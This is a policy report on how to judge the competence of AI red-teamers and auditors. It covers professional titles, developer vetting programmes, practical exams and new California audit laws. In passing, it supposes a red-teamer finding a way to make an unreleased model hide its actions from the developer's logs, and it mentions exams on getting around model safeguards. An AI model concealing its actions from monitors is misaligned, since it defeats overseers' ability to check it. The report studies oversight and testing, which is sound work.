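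For security testers, however, the assessors judge technical skill mostly by exam rather than from the record. A tester must hold a current exam certificate at the right level, and can then leave the three statements on knowledge and experience blank. The written evidence covers communication, management, integrity and commitment. Chartered applicants must also show significant experience of leading tests, and CREST gives the example of having renewed a team-leader qualification at least once.

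The titles are therefore weak evidence that assessors can judge a tester's technical skill from a file, because in this specialism an exam tests that skill. A certifier of AI red-teamers could do the same only if it had an exam that people trusted. A certifier of AI auditors might learn more from the Council's specialism in cyber security audit and assurance, where The Cyber Scheme's form has no such exemption and applicants must use their work to prove their knowledge. Even there, assessors can draw on more settled standards than AI auditing has.

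The Cyber Scheme's *Professional Registration* lists the price of applying through the scheme as £775 plus VAT, including the Council's fees. Since the Council raised its prices in May 2026, CREST has charged members £560 and everyone else £800, plus VAT. CREST refunds the Council's registration fee if the application fails.

CIISec's *Candidate Guidance* (2025) requires Chartered applicants to be full members of CIISec, a professional institute. ISO/IEC 17024 warns against conditions like this, but a security tester who doesn't want to join can apply through CREST or The Cyber Scheme.

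The Cyber Scheme's guide gives no target time for a decision. Applicants must read its complaints and appeals process before they submit.

CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* explains that security testers who hold a title must keep proving their technical skill by passing a recognised exam every three years. They must also complete 75 hours of professional development over the same period, though the Council is still working out the detailed rules for those hours.

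### How CHECK uses the titles

CHECK is a UK government scheme for testing public-sector systems and critical national infrastructure. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves the companies that do the work. In November 2024 the NCSC stopped relying directly on approved exams and began to require the Council's titles, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024). Team leaders need at least the Principal title, and team members need the Practitioner title.

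Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to get their title, and existing team members had until 31 March 2026. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, anyone who missed the deadline could not work on CHECK tests until they had the title. New team members need the title before they start.

The Principal title is one of several conditions for leading a CHECK test. Everyone on a test team needs security clearance. A team leader must also be a permanent employee of one CHECK company and have a record of satisfactory work with customers, while team members can be subcontractors. A freelancer who earned the title through the interview route therefore could not lead a CHECK test.

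For the NCSC, the professional title works like a listed role, because the agency can check that someone holds it without reading their application. The NCSC still reviews individual work when a company joins CHECK. The company must submit two recent penetration test reports written by its proposed team leader, according to The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025).

### The EU's scientific panel

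The European Union reviewed candidates individually to choose 60 experts for a panel that supports enforcement of its AI Act. The experts advise on evaluating and classifying general-purpose AI models, and can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks. Their work is close to an AI auditor's, so the selection criteria are a useful comparison.

In the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission asked for four things:

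- a doctorate in a relevant field, or experience that counts as its equal
- a record of professional work, with "proven scientific impact" in AI research or in studying AI's effects
- expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation (with red-teaming given as an example), risk assessment and measuring computing power
- independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, at the time of applying and throughout the term

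Applicants had until 14 September 2025 to send a statement of up to two pages on what they could contribute, a CV (preferably no more than four pages), and a declaration of interests covering jobs, consulting and research funding from the past five years. They could add a statement from a public authority vouching for their expertise, and the Commission could ask for publications later.

Someone has to judge whether an applicant's experience is equivalent to a PhD and whether the applicant has "proven scientific impact". The call sets no minimum number of publications or years, so an applicant who had spent a decade on unpublished safety tests couldn't have predicted the outcome.

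The Commission also had to balance the panel by country and gender. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least four-fifths of members must come from the EU or the three other countries in the European Economic Area. No country in that group can have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a suitable person applies. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender is underrepresented.

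These rules seem to have affected who was selected. The European Commission has published the names and nationalities of the 60 experts, and 49 are from the countries that count towards the four-fifths, one more than the minimum of 48. An excellent Canadian or Japanese evaluator may not have been selected because few places were left for people from other countries.

Membership is a renewable two-year appointment, and the Commission doesn't certify its members as competent to audit AI systems. Rejection is even weaker evidence about a person's competence, because the Commission keeps a reserve list of people who met the criteria but didn't get a place, and its independence rule excludes anyone under contract to an AI developer, however skilled. But the Commission publishes members' CVs and declarations of interests, which certifiers seldom do, so outsiders can judge the people it chose.

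### OpenAI's red-teaming network

OpenAI didn't require applicants to its Red Teaming Network to have experience with AI systems. The company wanted people from more than two dozen fields, including chemistry, law, child safety and linguistics, and said it most valued their willingness to engage and offer their perspective. Applications closed on 1 December 2023.

This makes sense for a developer that wants a chemist to spot dangerous chemistry and has its own staff to run the tests. A certifier should also ask which projects an applicant worked on and what she found, because members might work as little as five to ten hours in a year. Two years in the network could mean 20 hours of red-teaming, or none if OpenAI never picked the member for a project.

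### Vetted access for security researchers

AI developers also vet security researchers who want a model to refuse fewer of their requests. These researchers mostly use the model to test other software, so approval is at best indirect evidence that they can test AI.

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming suspected vulnerabilities. They show government photo ID and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Penetration testing and red-teaming fall under Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, but decisions are taking longer because of demand.

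Applicants for Anthropic's Red Team Access submit evidence for review, much like a portfolio. A company's own red team has to describe its security programme and confirm that each test is authorised. It must also have members with recognised certificates in offensive security, public evidence of its work, or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, or with CREST or CHECK approval. Anthropic wants links it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

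OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak. Individuals can apply for its Blue tier, which supports defensive work, but the Red tier is for approved organisations that do penetration testing and red-teaming. Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, use a physical security key and prove their identity. OpenAI then considers trust, risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

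Both companies are mainly trying to keep their models away from people who would misuse them. They might safely approve an honest beginner with a plausible project, so a certifier would be wrong to treat approval as proof of skill. Approval gives the beginner access, which Anthropic says it can narrow or withdraw if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### When the best work is confidential

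Suppose a freelance red-teamer spends six weeks on an unreleased model and finds a way to make it hide its actions from the developer's logs. It is her best work, but her contract forbids her to name the client, the model or the method.

This problem is probably common. Members of OpenAI's network work under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI warns that projects may stay confidential indefinitely. Unpaid researchers can face limits too. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy requires researchers to coordinate with the company before they reveal a vulnerability. Anthropic supports their right to publish and asks only to agree on the timing, so these researchers may only have to wait.

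Applicants usually deal with confidential material by redacting it. The Cyber Scheme makes applicants responsible for removing sensitive data, and Anthropic accepts redacted test reports. Redaction works fairly well in penetration testing, where a tester can often black out the client's name and still show how she found a familiar type of flaw. It works less well in AI red-teaming if the attack itself is secret because other models might also be vulnerable to it. The redacted report might then show only that the red-teamer found a serious fault and the developer fixed it, which is too little to judge her skill.

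A certifier can instead ask someone who saw the work to vouch for it, as on The Cyber Scheme's attestation route. A freelancer would need a client to vouch, but the client's staff may be bound by the same confidentiality agreement or may resent a tester who delayed their launch. If only clients can confirm confidential work, developers also gain some control over who becomes certified to test them.

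Red-teaming work is sometimes documented publicly. OpenAI says it has published many of its red-teaming findings in system cards, which describe how a model was built and tested. Assessors can check a red-teamer's record against a card that credits her by name, but they learn little about her own work if the card combines the findings of, say, 40 people.

CHECK's remedy is stronger because every company's customer contracts must let it give the NCSC a copy of the report. The report must also name its author. The NCSC can therefore read confidential work without relying on the tester's summary. An AI certifier could ask developers for a similar clause and have its assessors sign confidentiality agreements. But a new certifier has little to offer in return, whereas the NCSC controls entry to a valuable market. Developers would also worry about assessors working for competitors, as many assessors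 would in a small field.

Finally, assessors can describe a similar system in the interview and ask the red-teamer how she would attack it. This protects the client, but it tests what she can do now, so her six weeks of work count only if they help her answer.

A certifier might reasonably accept a redacted summary with a client's confirmation for some competence statements and require at least one piece of open work for the others. The open-work requirement would be harder on people who can't afford unpaid research in their spare time.

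### When a team shares the credit

Assessors can't tell from a list of authors what an applicant for certification contributed to a paper. The seventh of twelve authors on an evaluation of whether a model can help with cyberattacks may have designed the tests, run them, or only corrected the draft.

According to The Cyber Scheme, applications often fall short because they say too little about what the applicant personally did. It tells applicants to write "I" instead of "we" where they can, and to explain what they were responsible for and what they decided. This helps honest applicants present their work clearly, but it doesn't prevent others from exaggerating their role.

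Written records can help show what each person did. Some papers state who contributed what, though often under broad labels such as "methodology" that the authors have negotiated among themselves. The history of a code repository shows who changed each file and when, but a reviewer who relied on it alone would give a lot of credit to someone who typed 5,000 lines and none to the colleague who noticed in a meeting that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

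The names on a test report may not show who did the work. Since the 2024 revision of the CHECK standard, any team leader who took part in a test can write the report, while the leader accountable for the test signs it off. The report must name both, but it may not name a team member who found the worst flaw.

Co-authors are a better source if the certifier asks them separately. The certifier could write to two of them before they see the applicant's account, ask what each author did, and compare the answers. Friends may still overstate the applicant's contribution, and a co-author who has fallen out with the applicant may understate it.

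In the interview, assessors can ask about things that aren't in the paper, such as which tests the team abandoned and why. Someone who designed the tests should remember, but a person who attended every meeting without making any of the decisions could also answer well.

Sometimes three people who designed tests together each truthfully say they designed them. Giving each a third of the credit would make no sense, since all three may be able to do this work well. The assessors need to know whether the applicant could design another evaluation without the other two, and a project she did with a different team would be much better evidence of that.

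## Certificates for red-teamers based on practical exams

A certifier can also ignore an applicant's history and test their skills directly. In a practical exam for red-teamers, a candidate gets a system to attack, a time limit and usually a report to write. Some of these exams currently require no prior experience, so they are open to independent researchers whose job titles match no list, as well as to people who have never tested anything.

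### Four certificates compared

Hack The Box, a security training company, launched its Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) certificate in April 2026. The company's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) describes a seven-day exam in which candidates assess a simulated company's AI systems. Candidates must also write a commercial-quality report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. The general rules in its *Academy Certifications* require candidates to finish the whole matching course first, which would mean 12 modules for the COAE, though the rules don't name that certificate.

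In *Retex*, a blog post about earning the COAE, Belt says the exam is unproctored. He describes himself as a penetration tester on an internship. His experience attacking ordinary systems carried over, but he had to work hard at the mathematics behind some attacks on machine-learning models. A rule requiring years in a listed role might well have excluded him.

Learn Prompting, which runs courses on using and attacking language models, charges $299 for the 24-hour online exam for its *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)*. The certification requires no experience, and the preparatory course is optional.

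TryHackMe, another training company, aims its AI1 certificate at beginners. According to TryHackMe's *AI1 Exam Guide*, candidates have 48 hours to complete 13 practical scenarios, which should take six to eight hours, and need 70% to pass.

8kSec's *Certified AI Security Researcher* (CAISR) certificate is for experienced testers. Candidates spend 24 hours attacking a practice system and have another 24 hours to write their report.

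| Certificate | Entry conditions | Exam length | Supervision | Who marks | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAE | Matching 12-module course, under the general rules | 7 days | None, according to Belt | Hack The Box, which allows itself up to 20 business days | No expiry |
| AIRTP+ | None | 24 hours | Not stated | Not stated | One year on one sales page, not stated on another |
| AI1 | None | 48-hour window | None | Software, with AI help on written answers | 3 years |
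| CAISR | 8kSec's own training class | 24 hours, plus 24 for the report | Not stated | A member of 8kSec's review board, within 5 business days | Not stated |

None of the four issuers describes checking candidates' past work. 8kSec says candidates need prior experience, but the only condition it describes enforcing is completion of its class. Candidates for the COAE and CAISR therefore qualify by taking the issuer's training. Any newcomer who can pay can take it, but the issuer, like BABL AI, has an interest in passing its own students.

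Claims about the career benefits of these certificates are best read as marketing. On *AI Red Teaming*, another sales page for the AIRTP+, Learn Prompting quotes an average salary of $191,000 and invites holders to tell recruiters they are in the top 1% of AI red-teaming experts. The salary figure is for people with at least two years' experience, so it doesn't show what a newcomer with the certificate would earn. To support the 1% claim, someone would have to rank everyone in the field. TryHackMe calls AI1 beginner-friendly but lists security architect among the jobs it can help people qualify for.

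### Whose work is it, and who marks it?

An unsupervised exam leaves some doubt about who did the work. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end online exams from March 2026 because of cheating with AI, according to the OECD's *ACCA Ends Online Exams After Surge in AI-Powered Cheating* (2025). Some issuers do supervise their exams, including OffSec, which also trains security testers. It opened dates for its AI Red Teamer (OSAI) exam from 15 July 2026, with a proctor for the full 24 hours.

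It's hard to tell how much of the skill shown in OffSec's exam for AI red-teamers is the candidate's own, because OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage. OffSec bans AI chatbots in most of its other exams, on the grounds that using one is like getting help from another person. Red-teamers use AI at work, so an exam that bans it tests them under unusual conditions. But a pass with AI shows what the candidate can do with a particular assistant, and a client may also want to know whether she would notice the assistant's mistakes.

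Automated marking can be inconsistent. In May 2025, Strzelec and Boldura's *Inside TryHackMe’s AI-Powered Certification Grading System* reported that the AI marker for the company's earlier certificates gave the same answer the same score 72% of the time. In one test, it marked a single report summary 50 times and gave it 12 out of 20 in 36 runs, 14 in 13 runs and 13 once. Of these scores, only 14 reaches a pass mark of 70%.

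One answer seldom decides an exam, and TryHackMe says it manually reviews results close to the pass mark. Strzelec and Boldura also point out that human markers disagree with each other, and that other issuers who mark written reports don't publish how often their markers agree. An employer therefore can't tell whether 8kSec's review board is more consistent than TryHackMe's software.

### What a pass shows

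OffSec publishes enough of its marking scheme for the OSAI exam to show what earns points. The candidate faces ten machines, eight of which carry points. The other two have no deliberate weakness and are there for realism. Each AI-focused machine is worth 15 points, each conventional one is worth 10, and a final machine that controls the network is worth 5. For the total to reach 100, five of the eight must be AI-focused.

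The pass mark is 75. A candidate who scored on only three of the AI-focused machines would reach 70 at most, so everyone who passes has scored on at least four. OffSec also requires a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. Passing the exam is good evidence of a skill that two years in a listed job might not have required.

But a candidate gets no credit for recognizing that one of the two sound machines has no weakness, although she saves some time. She also knows from the exam guide that the other eight can be broken. On a real project, nobody can promise that there is a fault left to find, and part of the job is deciding when to stop looking.

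Examiners can mark a practical exam consistently because they know in advance what is wrong with the system. A pass therefore shows that someone can find known kinds of flaw in a prepared system within a time limit. Work-sample tests have long been used in older occupations, but none of the four issuers cites evidence in its certificate description that holders do better on real AI projects.

### From the exam to an unreleased model

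The exams for the four certificates should help a red-teamer with part of the work of testing an unreleased model, such as finding ways around its safeguards or attacking the software that connects it to a company's data. The certificates concentrate on these security problems. None lists among its topics how to judge whether a model's chemistry advice is dangerous or whether the model hides its actions from the people monitoring it.

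The red-teamer also has to work out how often a fault occurs. If a model leaks private data in one out of 100 conversations, someone who tries 100 separate conversations will miss the leak more than a third of the time. An exam that awards points for one successful attack doesn't test whether she understands this. It could test this by requiring her to estimate how often the attack works and how sure she is of that estimate.

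Exams test some judgement about severity. AI1 candidates score the likelihood and impact of several threats and decide which to deal with first, and in their reports CAISR candidates analyse the impact of each flaw. However, the issuer chooses the facts about the fictional company, and its examiners have a view of the right answer. With a new model, the facts may be missing. For example, the severity of a partly correct answer about a toxin depends on what else a malicious user would need, and a red-teamer may have to ask a toxicologist.

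Containment is the biggest gap in what these exams test. OffSec gives each candidate a dedicated environment with no other learners connected, and 8kSec also supplies a dedicated lab. This is a sensible way to run an exam, but it means the issuer has already isolated the test from other people's systems. According to Meta, the testing company in its case made its mistake at this step. An examiner could test for containment by giving candidates a badly isolated environment and asking them to make it safe before starting. Candidates who began attacking without checking the isolation would fail, however many flaws they found.

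### APEX: an exam that also asks about experience

Security Arsenal, a security-testing company, has designed a certificate that considers past work as well as an exam. Applicants for its Advanced Penetration Engineering Expert (APEX) must document professional experience of attacking systems with permission, or equivalent work. They also need examples of how they have set the limits of a test, carried it out safely and reported the results. *APEX · prerequisites* recommends three or more years of experience but calls this "a recommendation, not a gate", and the company offers an experience review to people whose records don't fit.

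APEX, though, is for people who use AI to test other systems, not for AI red-teamers. Security Arsenal says that holding it is no evidence of skill at testing AI itself.

APEX doesn't appear to be operating yet. In early September 2026, Security Arsenal's *APEX · governance* gave no launch date and said the recording of candidates was under privacy review "before enrollment opens". Security Arsenal's *APEX · open decisions* lists the experience minimum, the exam length and the pass standard as unsettled, although the company has set a price of $6,500. APEX is therefore useful as an example of a design, but not yet as evidence of how well that design works.

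Security Arsenal's *APEX · exam structure* argues that a tester can do well on a prepared target and then struggle with a real client's network, which several people may have set up over the years without documenting it. The argument is plausible, though the company cites no study and is selling the alternative, a planned exam in which each candidate would build a company network and then attack one that someone else had built. Examiners would add a fixed set of flaws so that they could compare scores, and a senior reviewer would judge any flaw the builder had left by accident.

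That reviewer would have to decide whether an unexpected finding was real and how much credit it deserved, much as an assessor does with a portfolio. An exam that is more like open-ended work therefore requires some of the judgement that a fixed marking scheme avoids.

APEX would also fail anyone who acted outside the agreed scope or switched off a safety control. A certifier of AI red-teamers could adopt this rule without the rest of the exam.

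### Could an auditor qualify this way?

Practical exams suit red-teaming because other people can usually check whether an attack worked. If a candidate makes a chatbot reveal a customer's address, an examiner can repeat her steps and see the address. The examiner doesn't need to know who employed her or how long she has done the job.

An audit conclusion is harder to check than a red-teamer's result. An auditor who concludes that a hiring tool meets a fairness criterion has spent months deciding which records to request, whom to believe and when she had enough evidence. Readers also need to know that she could have reached the opposite conclusion without losing her next contract.

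An exam can't reproduce the pressure to soften a report on a real company. A candidate who writes a harsh report on a fictional company loses nothing and may even get extra marks for it. An exam result also can't establish independence in advance, because independence depends on the assignment. The same auditor may be independent of one developer but have worked for another last year.

Still, simulated audits like EC-Council's could test more than the multiple-choice exams ISACA and PECB use. A more demanding version might give candidates three days to review 60 documents, including two policies that contradict each other and a test sample too small to support the developer's main claim. An actor could play a manager who keeps promising to send the missing records. The right answer might be that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

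A three-day simulation would give every candidate the same evidence, which a portfolio review can't do. But it would still be much shorter than most audits, and examiners would have to agree beforehand on what a good auditor would conclude, with few settled standards to guide them. A certifier could reasonably use a simulation to test how candidates weigh evidence, and rely on conflict-of-interest rules for each assignment to protect independence.

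### How long a pass stays useful

Exam content loses value when candidates share it. According to TryHackMe's *Cheating*, the company regularly rotates its questions and scenarios. Security Arsenal plans to retire each target after one use.

Exam content also goes out of date as AI changes. If an exam allows AI assistants, it may get easier as they improve, so 75 points on the OSAI exam could take less skill in 2028 than in 2026. New exams take time to write. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported in July that ISC2, a cybersecurity certifier, was recruiting volunteers to define what its planned AI security exam should cover and hoped to begin beta testing in early 2027.

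Issuers differ on how long a certificate should last. Learn Prompting has advertised one year, and TryHackMe gives three. Security Arsenal chose two because it thought three was too long for a field where models and their faults change so quickly. None of these periods comes with data on how fast holders' skills go out of date.

Some certificates can be renewed without another exam. OffSec's expiring certificates last three years, and holders can renew them by, for example, earning 120 continuing education credits. Security Arsenal would require 40 hours of recent work and a half-day assessment of what had changed. Courses could count for at most 15 of those hours, which is stricter than PECB's rule.

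Hack The Box's certificates never expire. The company says in *Certificate Validation* that it constantly updates its labs and course modules, but the updates don't change what people who passed an older version were tested on. An employer who sees a COAE certificate in 2030 should ask when the holder took the exam and what kinds of AI system it covered.

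## What laws and standards ask of audit organisations

Recent laws and standards on AI auditing mostly set conditions for the audit organisation and let it choose who does the audit. A firm can be independent of the developer and keep excellent records but still send someone who has never tested a model.

California is the first US state to regulate who may carry out AI audits, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains that the laws are meant to stop AI companies from being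 the only judges of their own technology. However, neither law requires a company to have an audit.

### AB 1405: registration and disclosure

Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an AI auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation that assesses an AI system for a third party. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A red-teamer hired by a developer to look for new ways around a chatbot's safeguards probably doesn't have to register if no state law requires those safeguards.

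An auditor that registers must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

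The agency publishes this information, except for any trade secrets the auditor has redacted from the procedure. The law sets no minimum competence for registration, so the independent researcher in the earlier example could leave the certifications line blank and still receive a registration number. Newcomers can therefore join the register more easily than they could qualify under a role list, but so can people with no relevant skill.

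Disclosure helps clients who can interpret what they read. A company seeking an auditor for its hiring tool may see ISACA's AAIA on one auditor's page and OffSec's OSAI on another's. It would need to know that only OSAI has a practical exam, and the law doesn't require the agency to explain this. A 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *AB 1405* would at least have required auditors to name the body behind each certification and the types of AI system they were enrolling to audit, but the enacted law requires neither.

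Registered auditors must show their registration number in their advertising. The agency must say on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but the adverts don't have to say so. A client who sees only the number may assume the state has tested the auditor.

### Who decides whether the team is good enough?

AB 1405 requires an auditor to ensure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to do it competently, including any specialised expertise. Applying this requirement to the team as a whole makes sense because an audit of a hiring tool, for example, may need a statistician, an employment lawyer and someone who understands the software.

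The auditor judges its own team, and the law doesn't provide for a check before the audit begins. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, but a client that knows too little about AI to choose a good auditor may not recognise a bad audit.

The audit report must cover the scope, results and limitations of the audit, and the auditor must sign a statement that it followed the law. But the report goes to the audited company and doesn't have to name the people who did the testing, so it won't necessarily help a certifier check what an applicant contributed. In the UK's CHECK scheme, by contrast, the report must name its author. California requires auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years, and a certifier could use those instead if the firm and its client agreed.

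The law treats licensed accountants who do attestation or assurance work as meeting its standards on independence and competence, provided they follow their profession's own rules. Those rules include a duty of professional competence, so an accounting firm can't properly accept work it doesn't understand. Still, this is the closest either law comes to listing qualifying roles, and people can earn an accountancy licence without ever testing an AI system. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates, whereas a statistician would answer to the agency.

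The law is much more specific about independence than about skill. An auditor can't have a financial, business or employment interest likely to impair its objectivity, although reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. It can't assess its own work or assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Individuals can't seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. Under the enacted law, they could accept one the day after finishing a favourable audit, as long as they hadn't sought or negotiated it during the audit.

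Any violation can lead to removal from the register, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency can adopt further professional standards, including on competence, so it could require particular credentials or evidence of each person's work without a new law.

### SB 813: designation on application

SB 813 provides for individual review, but the applicant is an organisation. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. The agency must consider at least four things when it writes its criteria:

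- whether the organisation assesses the risks of AI systems and identifies the metrics and methods behind its assessments
- whether it employs or otherwise engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise"
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it

An organisation can "otherwise engage" people, which could include freelance specialists. The independent researcher might therefore work for a designated organisation as a contractor even without a certificate.

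A designated organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, though it can hire a different organisation next time. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. The comparison is sound on payment, because in both cases the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. It has little bearing on skill, since even a very competent evaluator would face the same pressure.

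The agency also has to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They must take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
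- lapses in cybersecurity

Suppose the agency designates an organisation because it has two experienced biosecurity evaluators, and both leave to work for a developer. The organisation has done nothing wrong, so it's unclear whether any of these grounds applies. It must report changes to the information in its application, but only once a year. Unless the agency asks for earlier notice, the organisation could remain designated for months with nobody who understands biological risks. AB 1405 would still require a competent team for any covered audit, but the organisation itself would judge whether its team was competent.

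### What the agency still has to decide

SB 813 leaves the agency to decide what "sufficient technical expertise" means. The agency could accept degrees, certificates or years of experience, which would create a role list inside an individual review. It could instead have experts read evaluations that the organisation's staff have carried out, or ask the organisation to explain why its staff are sufficiently qualified.

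The agency also has to decide who needs the expertise. If one well-known scientist is enough, an organisation could put her name on the application and have junior staff do the testing. If everyone needs it, the organisation can't train newcomers. A sensible compromise would be to require an expert to lead each evaluation and sign for the parts she supervised.

The expertise needed also depends on the risk. Someone who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks may know nothing about toxins, but the law doesn't require the agency to designate organisations for particular kinds of risk. If the agency did so anyway, it could ask for different evidence in each area, and clients would better understand what a designation meant.

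The enacted law doesn't say how long a designation lasts. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had the Attorney General designate organisations for renewable three-year periods. Courts would also have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if one of these organisations had certified its model, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive in such a case. This reduces the harm from designating an incompetent organisation, whose approval might otherwise have shielded a careless developer.

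As of June 2026, the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee described the verification organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system went beyond the minimum. The enacted law has no commission. The agency must consider existing standards when it develops its criteria, but it doesn't have to write its own safety standards first. It may therefore have to judge how well organisations measure risk before there is an agreed way to measure it.

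The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what testing a model involves, but they work for companies that the designated organisations will assess, so they might favour criteria that those companies' usual evaluators already meet.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the agency's deadlines forward. The application requirements and designation criteria, which SB 813 had required by 1 January 2028, are now due by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The registry was due by 1 January 2029 and should now open by 1 December 2027, so auditors will have about a year to register before registration becomes mandatory.

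The agency therefore had less than eight months from the order to define expertise, so it may be tempted to adopt a list of existing credentials.

The order also convened experts to advise on changes to state law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) lists four changes for them to consider: placing verification organisations inside AI companies, having those organisations verify the companies' safety filings, requiring an emergency "kill switch" that those organisations would test, and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. The first three would give evaluators more to do, but none of the four concerns evaluators' qualifications.

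Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). All four have worked on technology policy or governance.

The report proposes that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licence of any that fails to maintain enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would help in the biosecurity example, because losing expertise would itself be grounds for revocation. But CalMatters' summary mentions no credentials, hours or test for measuring expertise, so the central problem in SB 813 would remain.

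The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that AI companies don't choose their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Officials who assigned the work would need to know which risks each organisation could test for, and they couldn't learn that from a single designation for all of AI.

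Licensed organisations would also turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Designing a test takes different skills from running one, so a licence covering both would need evidence of each, such as a test the organisation had designed and an evaluation it had carried out.

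All of this would need legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly when he takes office in January. The state would also need money for reviewers. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Under that version, auditors would simply enrol and the public could report misconduct. Judging the expertise of each organisation's staff would presumably cost more.

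### Other rules that look at the team

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree, with some exceptions, to have adequately qualified outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets.

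For evaluation teams, the code suggests several kinds of evidence. One is a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience. Another is having designed a published or widely used method for evaluating the risk. A third is three years of applied work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new. The code therefore works as a role list that also accepts equivalent experience. The independent researcher might qualify through her three years of testing.

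The developer initially decides whether an evaluator is qualified, whereas the European Commission chose the members of the EU's scientific panel. A developer that searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. A very strict reading of "qualified" could therefore reduce outside testing. The EU's AI Office could lower this risk by asking developers which evaluators they turned down and why.

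ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifying organisation must determine what its auditors need to know about AI, check that they know it, and give each audit team the right mix of skills. An accreditation body can then check whether the organisation does this properly. This check is more demanding than disclosure, but it mainly covers how the organisation chooses its auditors.

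In an earlier scheme, Malta assesses a team's combined expertise. Under a 2018 law, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority approves systems auditors, who examine technology that its owners want the state to certify. The scheme began with blockchain systems and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. An applicant can bring together experts in different fields, and the authority judges whether together they cover the necessary subjects.

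The approach carries over well to AI audits, but the judgement may be harder to make. An expert can work out much of what a smart contract will do by reading its code, but reading a language model's code shows very little about how it will respond to a particular request. Skill at code review would therefore be weaker evidence that someone can audit a language model than that she can audit a smart contract.

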